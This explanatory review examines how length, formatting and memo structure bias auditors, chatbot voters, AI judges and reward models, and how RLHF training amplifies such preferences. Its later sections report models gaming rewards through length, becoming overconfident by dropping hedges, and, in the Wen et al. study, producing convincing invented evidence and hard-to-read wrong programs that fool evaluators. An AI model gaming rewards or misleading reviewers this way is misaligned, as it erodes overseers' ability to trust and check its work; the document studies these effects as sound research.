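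The preparers read 126 pieces of evidence about a company modelled on a real one that had suffered a fraud. Each wrote a memo in one of the formats (18 preparers per format), then rated ten features of the company from 1 ("highly likely to be a problem area") to 10 ("highly unlikely"). Two people from the real audit had identified four of the features as serious weaknesses and six as strengths, and three audit partners confirmed this, so the researchers could judge how accurate the ratings were. Each reviewer was paired at random with a preparer and saw the same evidence. The reviewer then saw the preparer's memo and ratings before rating the ten features.

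| Average | Supporting memo | Balanced memo | Component memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of evidence in the memo | 21.0 | 27.9 | 51.9 |
| Of these, favourable to the company | 7.9 | 14.6 | 33.4 |
| Preparers' rating of the six strengths | 6.89 | 7.43 | 7.28 |
| Preparers' rating of the four weaknesses | 3.89 | 3.94 | 5.61 |
| Reviewers' rating of the four weaknesses | 4.04 | 3.92 | 4.60 |

Preparers who wrote component memos were much too lenient about the weaknesses (p = 0.001 for the difference between formats), but rated the strengths about the same as everyone else. They were worse at telling weak controls from strong ones, with average ratings of the two differing by only 1.67 points, compared with 3.00 for supporting memos and 3.49 for balanced ones.

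Component memos contained more unfavourable evidence than the others, about 18 pieces compared with about 13, if every piece that wasn't favourable was unfavourable. Agoglia and colleagues suggest that each piece of evidence gets less weight as the total grows. Even troubled companies have more good features than bad ones, so asking for more evidence mostly brings in good features. A long memo can therefore mention every weakness and still leave its author thinking that the company is fairly sound.

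Reviewers corrected much of this. Their ratings of the weaknesses didn't differ significantly between formats (p = 0.40), although those who had read component memos were still about 0.6 points more lenient. When the researchers split these 18 reviewers by experience reviewing control environments, the more experienced half gave an average rating of 3.79, in line with the other formats, and the less experienced half gave 5.03.

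This weakly supports the idea that experience protects a reviewer. Each half had only about nine people, who had rated their own experience. The two tests of whether experience mattered more for component memos gave p-values of 0.024 and 0.029, but both tests were one-tailed, meaning they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-tailed tests, one p-value would be just under 0.05 and the other just over.

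It is also unclear what the less experienced reviewers were responding to. They may have stayed close to the preparer's ratings, which were in front of them, and paid little attention to the memo's format. The memos differed in content too, so the study doesn't compare the same text with and without headings. All the reviewers had the full evidence, whereas the tax lawyer would be working mostly from the memo itself, so she would have a harder time correcting its verdict.

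### A draft with no one to suspect

Reviewers can usually guess why a junior might slant a memo. Deciding that a debt is doubtful means more work and perhaps an argument with the client. An AI model has no such motive to be optimistic, as the Wisconsin School of Business notes in its account of an experiment on how 115 financial executives judged audit evidence from a person or an AI system.

A model's memo can be one-sided. In *Testing Gen AI platforms*, ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes an informal test it ran in September 2025. Claude judged a fictional client to be low risk, citing a "long-established audit relationship" and "no explicit evidence of control deficiencies". It missed that the client had a new finance director and high turnover among finance staff, both of which might point to weak controls. A reviewer might suspect a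 junior who wrote this of trying to avoid some testing, but could accept the same reasoning from a model as impartial.

Models have improved a great deal since then, but auditors still find related faults. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on audit tasks, auditors compared the agents' workpapers with ones that human auditors had completed. Some agents read only the most obvious document and concluded that the information they needed didn't exist, when a fuller record contained it. Another recurring fault was failing to leave items open, which is especially hard for a reviewer to catch because a file with no open items looks finished. Reviewers also don't normally have a good set of completed workpapers to compare against, as the auditors in this test did.

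The person who writes the prompt can also supply the missing motive. A finance manager who asks for "a memo explaining why this debt is collectible" will probably get a stylized one, and the reviewer may never see the request. Reviewers can discount such a memo without believing that the model wants anything. In the earlier calculation, a conclusion lost value because the junior reached it too often when it was wrong, whatever the reason. But a reviewer can't work out a model's tendencies by imagining herself in its place, so she has to learn them from its mistakes.

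### Accountants and AI drafts

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given accountants, auditors or tax advisers AI-written memos that differed in length or layout. Researchers have mostly varied who or what supposedly did the work.

The study closest to ordinary checking is an experiment by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), reported in the March draft of *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. They gave 813 finance and human resources managers five documents with planted errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Finance managers checked budget documents, and human resources managers checked job descriptions. The researchers randomly told them that the drafts came from an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. The documents were the same regardless of the stated source.

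The researchers scored the reviews with F1, the measure from the Dartmouth study. Here it is based on the share of errors that managers found and the share of their flags that were correct. The table shows how the two employee labels changed the score.

| | All managers | Employer has no AI agents on its organization chart | Employer has AI agents on its chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, AI tool | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
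| Change with "AI employee" | −0.004 | +0.015 | −0.069 |
| Change with "human employee" | +0.001 | −0.014 | +0.052 |

Overall, the label made no difference to how well managers found errors, although the Czech lawyers described earlier gave lower marks to documents labelled AI. The managers were not very good at finding errors under any label. A manager who found about half the errors, and whose flags were right about half the time, would score 0.5.

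The exception was managers whose employers already listed AI agents on their organization charts. Their score was about 16% lower when the draft came from an "AI employee" instead of an AI tool. They also assigned themselves less of the responsibility for the documents and were more likely to ask for another review. This could matter as more firms give their AI agents names and job titles, but only 23% of the managers in the initial survey worked for employers that listed agents on their charts. If the share was similar in the experiment, only about 60 of these managers saw each label. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary from BCG, the consulting firm whose staff worked on the study, puts the drop in errors found at 18% and doesn't mention that in the March draft the effect was confined to this subgroup.

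Other research has found that some auditors trust AI too little. Gies Business (2026), the University of Illinois's business school, describes two experiments in which auditors received advice from specialists who had used AI. Auditors who felt that AI threatened the value of their own skills discounted the advice even when it was good. In an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), the researchers report that these auditors were then more willing to accept aggressive estimates from the client's management, even though the advice had challenged those estimates.

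*Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (2022) examines whether the specificity of an explanation affects how differently auditors treat a human specialist and a computer system. Drawing on the two-route account of persuasion, it predicts that auditors given a vague explanation will rely on its source and favour the human, while those given a specific one will weigh the evidence. But a more specific explanation usually contains more information, so specificity isn't purely a matter of presentation.

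The nearest experiment in tax involved clients. *Client Suspicion of AI-Assistance in Tax Professional Communications* reports that 145 US taxpayers read an email either written by a person or refined by AI. They were imperfect at detecting the AI's involvement. The experiment tested whether suspicion would make them change tax preparer, and they did not have to check whether the advice was right.

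Some of the risk in reviewing AI drafts may come simply from starting with finished work. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy* found, as earlier studies had, that audit staff assessed a client's risks less accurately when their workpapers were already filled in with the previous year's material. In another experiment, summarized by NC State (2025), a data test turned up a warning sign of fraud, and auditors who had inherited the test were less likely to act on the warning than those who had helped develop it. The researchers think the auditors who inherited the test felt less ownership of it. An auditor who receives a finished memo from a model has inherited all of the analysis, however plainly the model sets it out.

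## Public votes and benchmark scores corrected for style

Experiments with professionals are small because professionals' time is expensive. Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models, has far more judges, but its operators know little about them. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes for the better one. The site names the models only after the vote. The question can be about anything, and the visitor doesn't need to know the right answer. The operators, once called LMSYS, then LMArena and now Arena, convert the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model described earlier.

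In 2024, GPT-4o-mini was near the top of that ranking despite being a small, cheap model, while the Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested whether presentation could explain this.

### How style control works

LMSYS measured four features of each answer: its length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their sum:

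d = (feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

This makes the difference proportional, so answers of 520 and 500 tokens give a d of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, though both pairs differ by 20 tokens. LMSYS then rescaled each feature so that the weights could be compared.

The formula works less well for formatting. An answer with one header and an answer with ten both score 1 against an answer with none. The weight for headers therefore depends heavily on whether an answer has any, and it can't show whether voters tire of too many.

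The rescaled differences, z, enter the choice model alongside the strengths of the two chatbots:

log odds(A chosen over B) = β_A − β_B + Σ γ_k × z_k

Here β_A and β_B are the chatbots' strengths, and γ_k is the weight of feature k. LMSYS estimated all of them together, then ranked the chatbots by β alone, which estimates how they would do if their answers matched in style. It also ran the model with only some of the features:

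| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length affects votes much more than formatting does. If LMSYS rescaled by the standard deviation, as is usual, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises the chance of winning an otherwise even matchup from 50% to 56%. The same advantage in lists, headers and bold text combined raises it to only 52%.

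The ranking still changed considerably:

| Model | Original rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained more from the correction for formatting than from the correction for length, although length has the larger weight. How far a model moves also depends on how much its style differs from its rivals'. When the correction leaves out length, the formatting weights include some of length's effect. Ranks can exaggerate small differences in score, and several models were tied for sixth place. Arena now publishes the range of ranks each model could hold given the uncertainty in its score.

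### Why a weight is not an effect

The weight for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when LMSYS added length to the model. The apparent preference for lists seems to have been mostly a preference for longer answers, which tend to contain more lists. Length could likewise be a proxy for something else. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps may make an answer both longer and better.

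The model does give each chatbot its own β, so a chatbot that is both better and wordier than the others on average doesn't automatically inflate the weight for length. But β is an average, so the weight can still be inflated if a chatbot's longer answers are also its better ones. The analysis of the contracts professors' choices lacked this safeguard, which may be one reason its weight for length was so much larger (0.634), though the two studies also measured length on different scales.

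LMSYS described its analysis as observational and hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting. The NeurIPS experiment with padded reviews was a randomized trial of length, with experts as judges.

### Tone, position and facts

The models in that ranking are out of date, but the weight for length had barely changed by April 2025, when LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the correction. An AI model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Length had a weight of 0.238, very positive tone 0.029, negative tone −0.043 and emojis −0.004. With these corrections, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

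Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but these figures don't adjust for which chatbot wrote each answer. Tone is also hard to separate from content. In one published example, a user asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The chatbot's correct reply, that this never happened and the question is nonsense, was classed as very negative.

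Some public rankings still correct votes for style. In 2026 a user called andreferretti reported that a new model was missing from Arena's style-controlled text data, and a member of staff added it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes style control for a rival ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists two more corrections, added in May 2026 for votes cast during ordinary chats. One corrects for a bias towards the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies in the conversation.

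None of these corrections measures whether an answer is true. To account for accuracy, Arena labelled more than 2 million factual claims in chatbots' answers and built a ranking that weights factual accuracy at 25% and votes at 75%. As of July 2026, users had to switch this ranking on, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*.

### Experts, crowd workers and AI judges

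Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, compared how different judges evaluated answers with known flaws. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some versions were correct, some contained factual errors, and some had the language mistakes of someone learning English. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Crowd workers, experts and two AI models chose between pairs of versions, and the researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, with the average set at 1,000.

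| Version | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Advanced learner's English | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Intermediate learner's English | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
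| Correct but half the length | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

Crowd workers rated the short correct answer lowest of these seven answers, below one with several major errors. Experts rated the answer with major errors lowest, and preferred a correct answer written in an intermediate learner's English to one with several minor errors. Both AI judges rated the answer in the intermediate learner's English lowest, below the one with major errors.

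Wu and Aji conclude that judges are more lenient toward factual errors than toward brevity or poor grammar. This holds for the crowd workers, but for the experts it holds only when the answer has a single minor error. The experts rated the answer with that error above the short correct answer and about level with the one in an advanced learner's English.

A gap between two Elo ratings converts into a chance of winning, P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)). The full-length correct answer would beat the one with major errors 59% of the time among crowd workers and 83% among experts. It would beat the half-length correct answer 67% of the time among crowd workers and 68% among experts. The experts penalised errors much more than the crowd workers did, but their preference for the longer of two correct answers was about as strong.

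Preferring longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, because a 50-word answer may leave out something useful. The questions were also general, so the experts' advantage may have come more from careful checking than from professional knowledge. The AI judges are now very old, but *Style Outweighs Substance* found in 2025 that AI judges still prioritized style over factual accuracy and safety.

### The case for rewarding length

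Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges mostly prefer long answers for the information in them. They divide an answer's quality into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability includes correctness, consistency and politeness, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass, the amount of information in the answer, grows with length. Hu and colleagues measure information mass by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much varied content the answer contains given the question.

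They tested this with GPT-4's answers to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answer with a standard one. They pasted each answer three times, which added length but no information, and the tripled answers lost to the originals more than half the time. Padding helped at NeurIPS, but there the researchers worked the repetition into the text, whereas an answer pasted three times is obviously odd.

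When the researchers changed the amount of information instead, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers when it had to write to a set length rose from 21% at an average of 146 words to 71% at 708, then fell to 67% at 913.

To compare answers without the influence of length, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write five standard answers to each prompt: one of up to 200 words, one of 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000. They matched each test answer with the standard answer in the same range. Twenty-five researchers and technology professionals who knew language models well also judged the answers. AlpacaEval instead uses a regression to estimate how often an answer would have won at equal length (last column of this table).

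| GPT-4's instructions | Human judges, ordinary standard answer | Human judges, standard answer of similar length | AI judge, corrected by regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% |

At similar lengths, people still preferred the detailed answers, but the lead over 50% was about half as large. Concise answers still lost badly, perhaps because the length ranges are so wide that a 40-word answer can face a 190-word one.

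The regression is meant to estimate what would happen at equal length, so the second column is the fairer comparison for its results. Hu and colleagues reject it because its results are far from the human judgements in the first column, with differences of about 24, 7 and 17 points. The differences from the second column are about 6, 2 and 10 points. The 10-point difference matters most, because the correction erased the whole lead of answers that people preferred even at similar lengths.

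We also can't use information mass to judge whether a preference for length is justified. Entropy doesn't depend on truth, so an invented ruling can add as much entropy to a tax memo as a real one. Desirability is supposed to reflect correctness, but the judges in these experiments had no answer key, so they could miss mistakes, and a longer memo has room for more of them.

### Rubrics written by experts

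A benchmark can score answers against a rubric, a list of items that experts want an answer to contain, instead of asking for an overall preference. The score is the share of available points that the answer earns. But a longer answer has more chances to earn points and usually loses none for irrelevant text.

HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's benchmark of 525 tasks based on clinicians' conversations with chatbots, penalises long answers. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) report in *MDIA* that it subtracts 0.0000294 from the score for every character beyond 2,000, so a 4,000-character answer loses about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

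Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, measured the effect of length in a test released in November. Physicians had written the rubrics, and an AI grader checked each point separately. The researchers asked two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, to interpret 406 cases "concisely but completely", with no instruction about length, or in detail. The median answer grew from about 500 characters in the concise version to 1,900 in the detailed one for DeepSeek, and from about 820 to 2,500 for Qwen. On average, scores rose by 0.058 per 1,000 characters. That is about twice HealthBench Professional's length penalty, but these answers were in Chinese, where 1,000 characters hold much more content than in English.

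Zhao and colleagues then used this slope to adjust the scores of ten models:

adjusted score = max(0, score − 0.0000575 × (L − L₀))

Here L is the answer's length, and L₀ is the median length for that type of case (1,151 characters for cases with a stated question and 1,730 for laboratory reports). Longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them, but an answer with a dangerous error scores zero regardless of length. The table shows the two models from the length experiment and four others, with scores for both types of case combined.

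| Model | Average characters | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 2,277 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1,776 | 0.338 | 0.319 |
| OpenEvidence | 1,695 | 0.402 | 0.385 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,594 | 0.307 | 0.295 |
| Kimi-K3 | 1,088 | 0.397 | 0.411 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 889 | 0.345 | 0.371 |

After correction for style, Doubao, the wordiest of the ten models, fell from fourth place to seventh, and OpenEvidence lost second place to Kimi. The medical model Baichuan-M4 came first with or without the correction. On laboratory reports alone, the order didn't change.

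### When a correction removes content

The slope of 0.058 combines the effects of length and content, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, so it is not a measure of bias. A model asked for a detailed interpretation will mention more diagnostic thresholds and follow-up tests, which the physicians' rubrics reward. If the extra points came from these additions, the adjustment removes credit the answers earned.

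Researchers could separate length bias from credit for content by padding the concise answers and running the grader again. Any rise in the score would be bias, and they could subtract that much from the scores of other long answers without penalising content. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this. Their grader may be less sensitive to padding than a judge who forms an overall impression, because it decides on each point separately.

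There are other reasons to penalise length. A clinician has to read the whole answer, and an answer that lists every possible diagnosis will earn points for the right one without helping her choose it. But a penalty applied for these reasons accounts for the reader's time, so its size should depend on how valuable that time is, and a slope fitted to two models' scores doesn't measure that.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco's results suggest how a length penalty can affect answers. They told their medical AI system to keep answers under 3,000 characters and to cut "verbosity, never content". The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the system's score on HealthBench Professional rose from 0.617 to 0.627, a change well within the margin of error.

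If the published scores include the length penalty, as the paper implies, we can estimate what they were without it. The penalty would have averaged about 0.07 for the long answers and 0.02 for the short ones, so their scores before the penalty would have been about 0.69 and 0.65. The short answers probably met fewer of the physicians' criteria, even though their published score was higher.

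## Reward models that learn to favour length and formatting

Developers use choices like those of Chatbot Arena's voters to rank chatbots and also to train them, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the people choosing slightly prefer long or heavily formatted answers, training can make a chatbot produce such answers regularly, and the tax lawyer will then see that style in both right and wrong drafts.

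### How a slight preference becomes a habit

RLHF has two stages. First, developers train a reward model on people's choices between answers, usually with the Bradley-Terry model described earlier. Then the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty stops the chatbot from drifting too far from the way it wrote before:

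objective = average score − β × (distance from the original chatbot)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. If training reaches the best possible value of this objective, the new probability of an answer y is:

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × exp(score(y) / β)

Suppose the original chatbot has two equally good drafts for every question, one of them 100 words longer, and writes each half the time. People choose the longer one 55% of the time, so the reward model learns to score it higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the longer draft by exp(0.20/0.1), about 7.4, so the chatbot writes it 88% of the time.

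| People choose the longer draft | Chatbot writes it after training, β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 69% | 88% |
| 55% | 88% | 99% |
| 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The people in this example pick the shorter draft 45 times in 100, but training does not preserve that mixture, because the longer draft scores a little higher every time. Even if the longer draft's content were worse, by enough to cancel half of its advantage in score, the chatbot would still write it 73% of the time with β at 0.1.

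The example assumes that the reward model learns people's preference exactly and that training runs to completion. In practice, training usually stops earlier, which weakens the effect, but reward models can also exaggerate the preference.

### Length as most of the reward

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether reward models learn to favour length, using three preference datasets and a small model that is now very old.

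| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the preferences came from | People comparing answers to general questions | Upvotes on technical answers | A language model prompted to write better and worse replies |
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the gain in score not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
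| Win rate over the original model, normal training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To calculate the fourth row, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bins and compared scores before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, answers of the same length scored hardly any better after training, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. The 2% is rough because few answers from before training were similar in length to those from after. When the researchers tripled β, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

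For the last row, they replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

This did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences. However, the win rates come from AI judges rather than people, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that these judges may themselves favour length.

The judges responded to more than length, though. On WebGPT, the model trained only for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged repetition, so the trained model had to reach its target length by describing things more fully. If so, a reward for length can improve content a little, and the more damaging finding is that the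 learned reward models added so little beyond that.

The reward models also favoured length more than the annotators whose choices they were trained on. WebGPT's annotators chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but among answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. It predicted the annotators' choices 61.5% of the time, not much better than always picking the longer answer. During training it remained uncertain about most pairs. It was most confident on pairs where annotators had chosen the longer answer, and when it was confidently wrong, they had usually chosen the shorter one. Length is easy to detect, so a reward model can learn to favour it from the easy pairs and learn little from the rest.

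One remedy is to balance the data so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones, but this worked well only on Stack, where the chatbot's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257 and the AI judges preferred them 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation between length and reward but reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

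### Lists, bold text, links and emojis

Formatting can enter training in the same way. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) first counted formats in existing data. In almost 50,000 Arena votes, lists appeared in 38.8% of winning answers and 31.7% of losing ones, and bold text appeared in 7.6% and 4.5%. Links and emojis were rare and only slightly more common in winning answers. In another set of answers, judged by GPT-4, the gap for bold text was wider, at 42.8% of winners and 16.8% of losers. These are only associations, and the winning answers were also longer.

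The researchers then took 200 answers with each format and removed only that format. A judge indifferent to formatting would prefer the formatted version half the time.

| Judge | Bold | Lists | Links | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 87.25% | 86.75% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 64.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 62% | 28% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 27% | 55% |
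| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50% | 58% | 26.5% |

The last four are open models that researchers use to score answers. Most of them strongly favoured bold text, but they differed on everything else, so a chatbot's formatting may depend on which reward model its developers used.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much data it takes to create such a preference. They deleted every answer containing lists from a training set and trained a reward model on the rest. The model preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the version with a list always won, the rate rose to 71.5% with pairs making up 0.14% of the data and to 77.5% with 0.7%. For bold text, adding 0.7% of such pairs raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%. The full set had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is about 500 pairs at most.

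These few pairs had so much influence partly because nothing contradicted them. The researchers had removed all other examples of the format, whereas in ordinary data some answers with lists lose their comparisons. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn to favour a format from very few examples, but the same 0.7% would probably have less effect in a normal dataset.

Chatbots trained with the biased reward models used more lists and bold text. The increase was larger when the chatbot kept writing new answers for the reward model to score than when it learned from a single batch. Even the reward model trained on data without these formats made a chatbot use them more.

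### Do the models go further than people?

Zhang's study had no human judges for its matched pairs, but Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used human judges for their own matched pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, list structure or jargon. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers then compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three AI judges.

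The reward models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. Their preference for structure was closer to people's than their preference for verbosity was. They disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of the pairs that tested structure, and favoured structured answers about as often as people did. A chatbot that turns everything into a list may therefore be using the format people prefer.

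Reward models and people disagreed more often on length, and on jargon and vagueness they disagreed in more than half of the pairs. The models chose the jargon-laden or vague answer much more often than people did. This could matter for professional drafts, since jargon can make a text look expert. However, the people judging jargon were online participants, and a tax lawyer may need terms that they found off-putting.

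Across all five features, the models disagreed with the majority of judges 39.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. Some of this disagreement must be noise, because a different set of three judges can easily produce a different majority. The rewrites also changed more than the intended feature. In one example about exercise, the "verbose" version added a recommendation to exercise for 30 minutes a day and a claim about cortisol, so a judge might have been responding to the new claims.

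### When the bias reverses

Length bias is a preference for longer answers, or sometimes shorter ones, that their content doesn't justify. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found both preferences in five reward models. They had a language model write a wrong solution and a correct one for each of a set of school maths problems. The wrong solutions averaged 184 words and the correct ones 171. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions to be longer, with an average of 477 words. The researchers recorded how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

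| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Concise, after correction | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

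The old DeBERTa model probably scored 83.7% by favouring the longer solution, which was always correct in this test, rather than by being good at maths. When the two solutions were about the same length, it did no better than guessing. The test included no verbose wrong solutions, and it would presumably have scored those too highly.

The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. Skywork-Qwen-8B's error rate rose from 15% to 29%. Fein and colleagues think developers overcorrected when they selected training data to remove the old preference for length. That is plausible, although some of the long rewrites may also have been worse solutions.

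The direction of length bias can depend on the material as well as the model. Skywork-Llama-8B penalized verbose maths, but its scores on a broader benchmark correlated positively with length (0.27). We therefore can't assume that a chatbot trained with a modern reward model is biased towards length, or that one producing short drafts has no length bias.

### Correcting one bias and moving another

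The last two columns of the table show the results of a correction that needs no retraining. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, h, before computing a score. Fein and colleagues averaged these numbers over the verbose correct solutions and over the concise ones. The difference between the averages, rescaled to length 1, gives a direction p that stands for verbosity. They then removed that direction from every answer:

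h_new = h − (p · h) p

The correction cut AllenAI-Llama-8B's gap between concise and verbose solutions from 25 points to about 6. DeBERTa's gap almost disappeared, but its score was near 50% for both, so the correction removed its bias without making it able to judge the maths. Average accuracy on a general benchmark hardly changed (70.1% before, 69.3% after). The same method failed for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or making something else worse.

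Other corrections have had side effects. OffsetBias, in the table of formats, is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several biases, but its preference for lists is 84%, compared with 68.5% for FsfairX. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on examples in which the exaggerated answer always lost. This reduced the models' disagreement with people by 3.4 points on length and 17.1 points on jargon, but increased it from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure, because the models' preferences on structure had already matched people's.

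Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, followed one correction through to the chatbot. They trained a small Llama model with a current reward model and subtracted points for every token, with four training runs at each strength of penalty. With the strongest penalty:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
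| How well that confidence separated right answers from wrong (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions without answer options | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have called the penalty a success.

The proposed explanation is that the penalty removed one way for the chatbot to raise its score, and training led it to another, which was to drop phrases like "I'm not entirely sure". These phrases add length, and reward models also give lower scores to answers that contain them. In Fein's tests, opening a correct answer with such a phrase made the reward models about 23 points less likely to score it above a wrong one. When length is penalised, dropping the phrases therefore raises the score in two ways. This explains the rise in confidence better than the 15-point fall in accuracy, which might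 also come from a penalty harsh enough to damage the chatbot in other ways. The experiment used only one small chatbot and one reward model, but it shows that shorter answers can be more confident and less accurate.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a real fix from a bias that has moved elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known. This is because the chatbot will write new answers after training, and these may exploit a feature that is rare in the fixed set. They recommend training a chatbot with the corrected reward model, or at least using the model to select among a chatbot's answers, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out a shifted bias.

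In one of their re-tests, a published adjustment for length reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across a whole set of questions. Among answers to the same question, however, all four newer reward models favoured shorter ones after the adjustment, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. The comparison within a question is the one that matters for training, because a chatbot can change its answer but not what the user asked.

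### Approval from reviewers short of time

The lawyer also needs to know whether training with reward models makes wrong drafts harder for people to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by having people judge a model's output from before and after such training. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program.

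After training, evaluators approved more of the model's answers, but hardly more of the answers were correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers about passages rose from 47% to 70% when the reward model was trained on Arena votes, and from 41% to 65% when it was trained on judgements of this task. For programs, where the reward was for passing two simple tests, acceptance rose from 30% to 48%. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained model's output as on the untrained model's, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

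Wen and colleagues didn't vary length or formatting. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing, both of which go beyond surface cues. Its wrong programs were harder to read. Evaluators who couldn't follow them relied on their own simple tests, which the programs passed. A draft can therefore get past a reviewer by being hard to check as well as by looking tidy.

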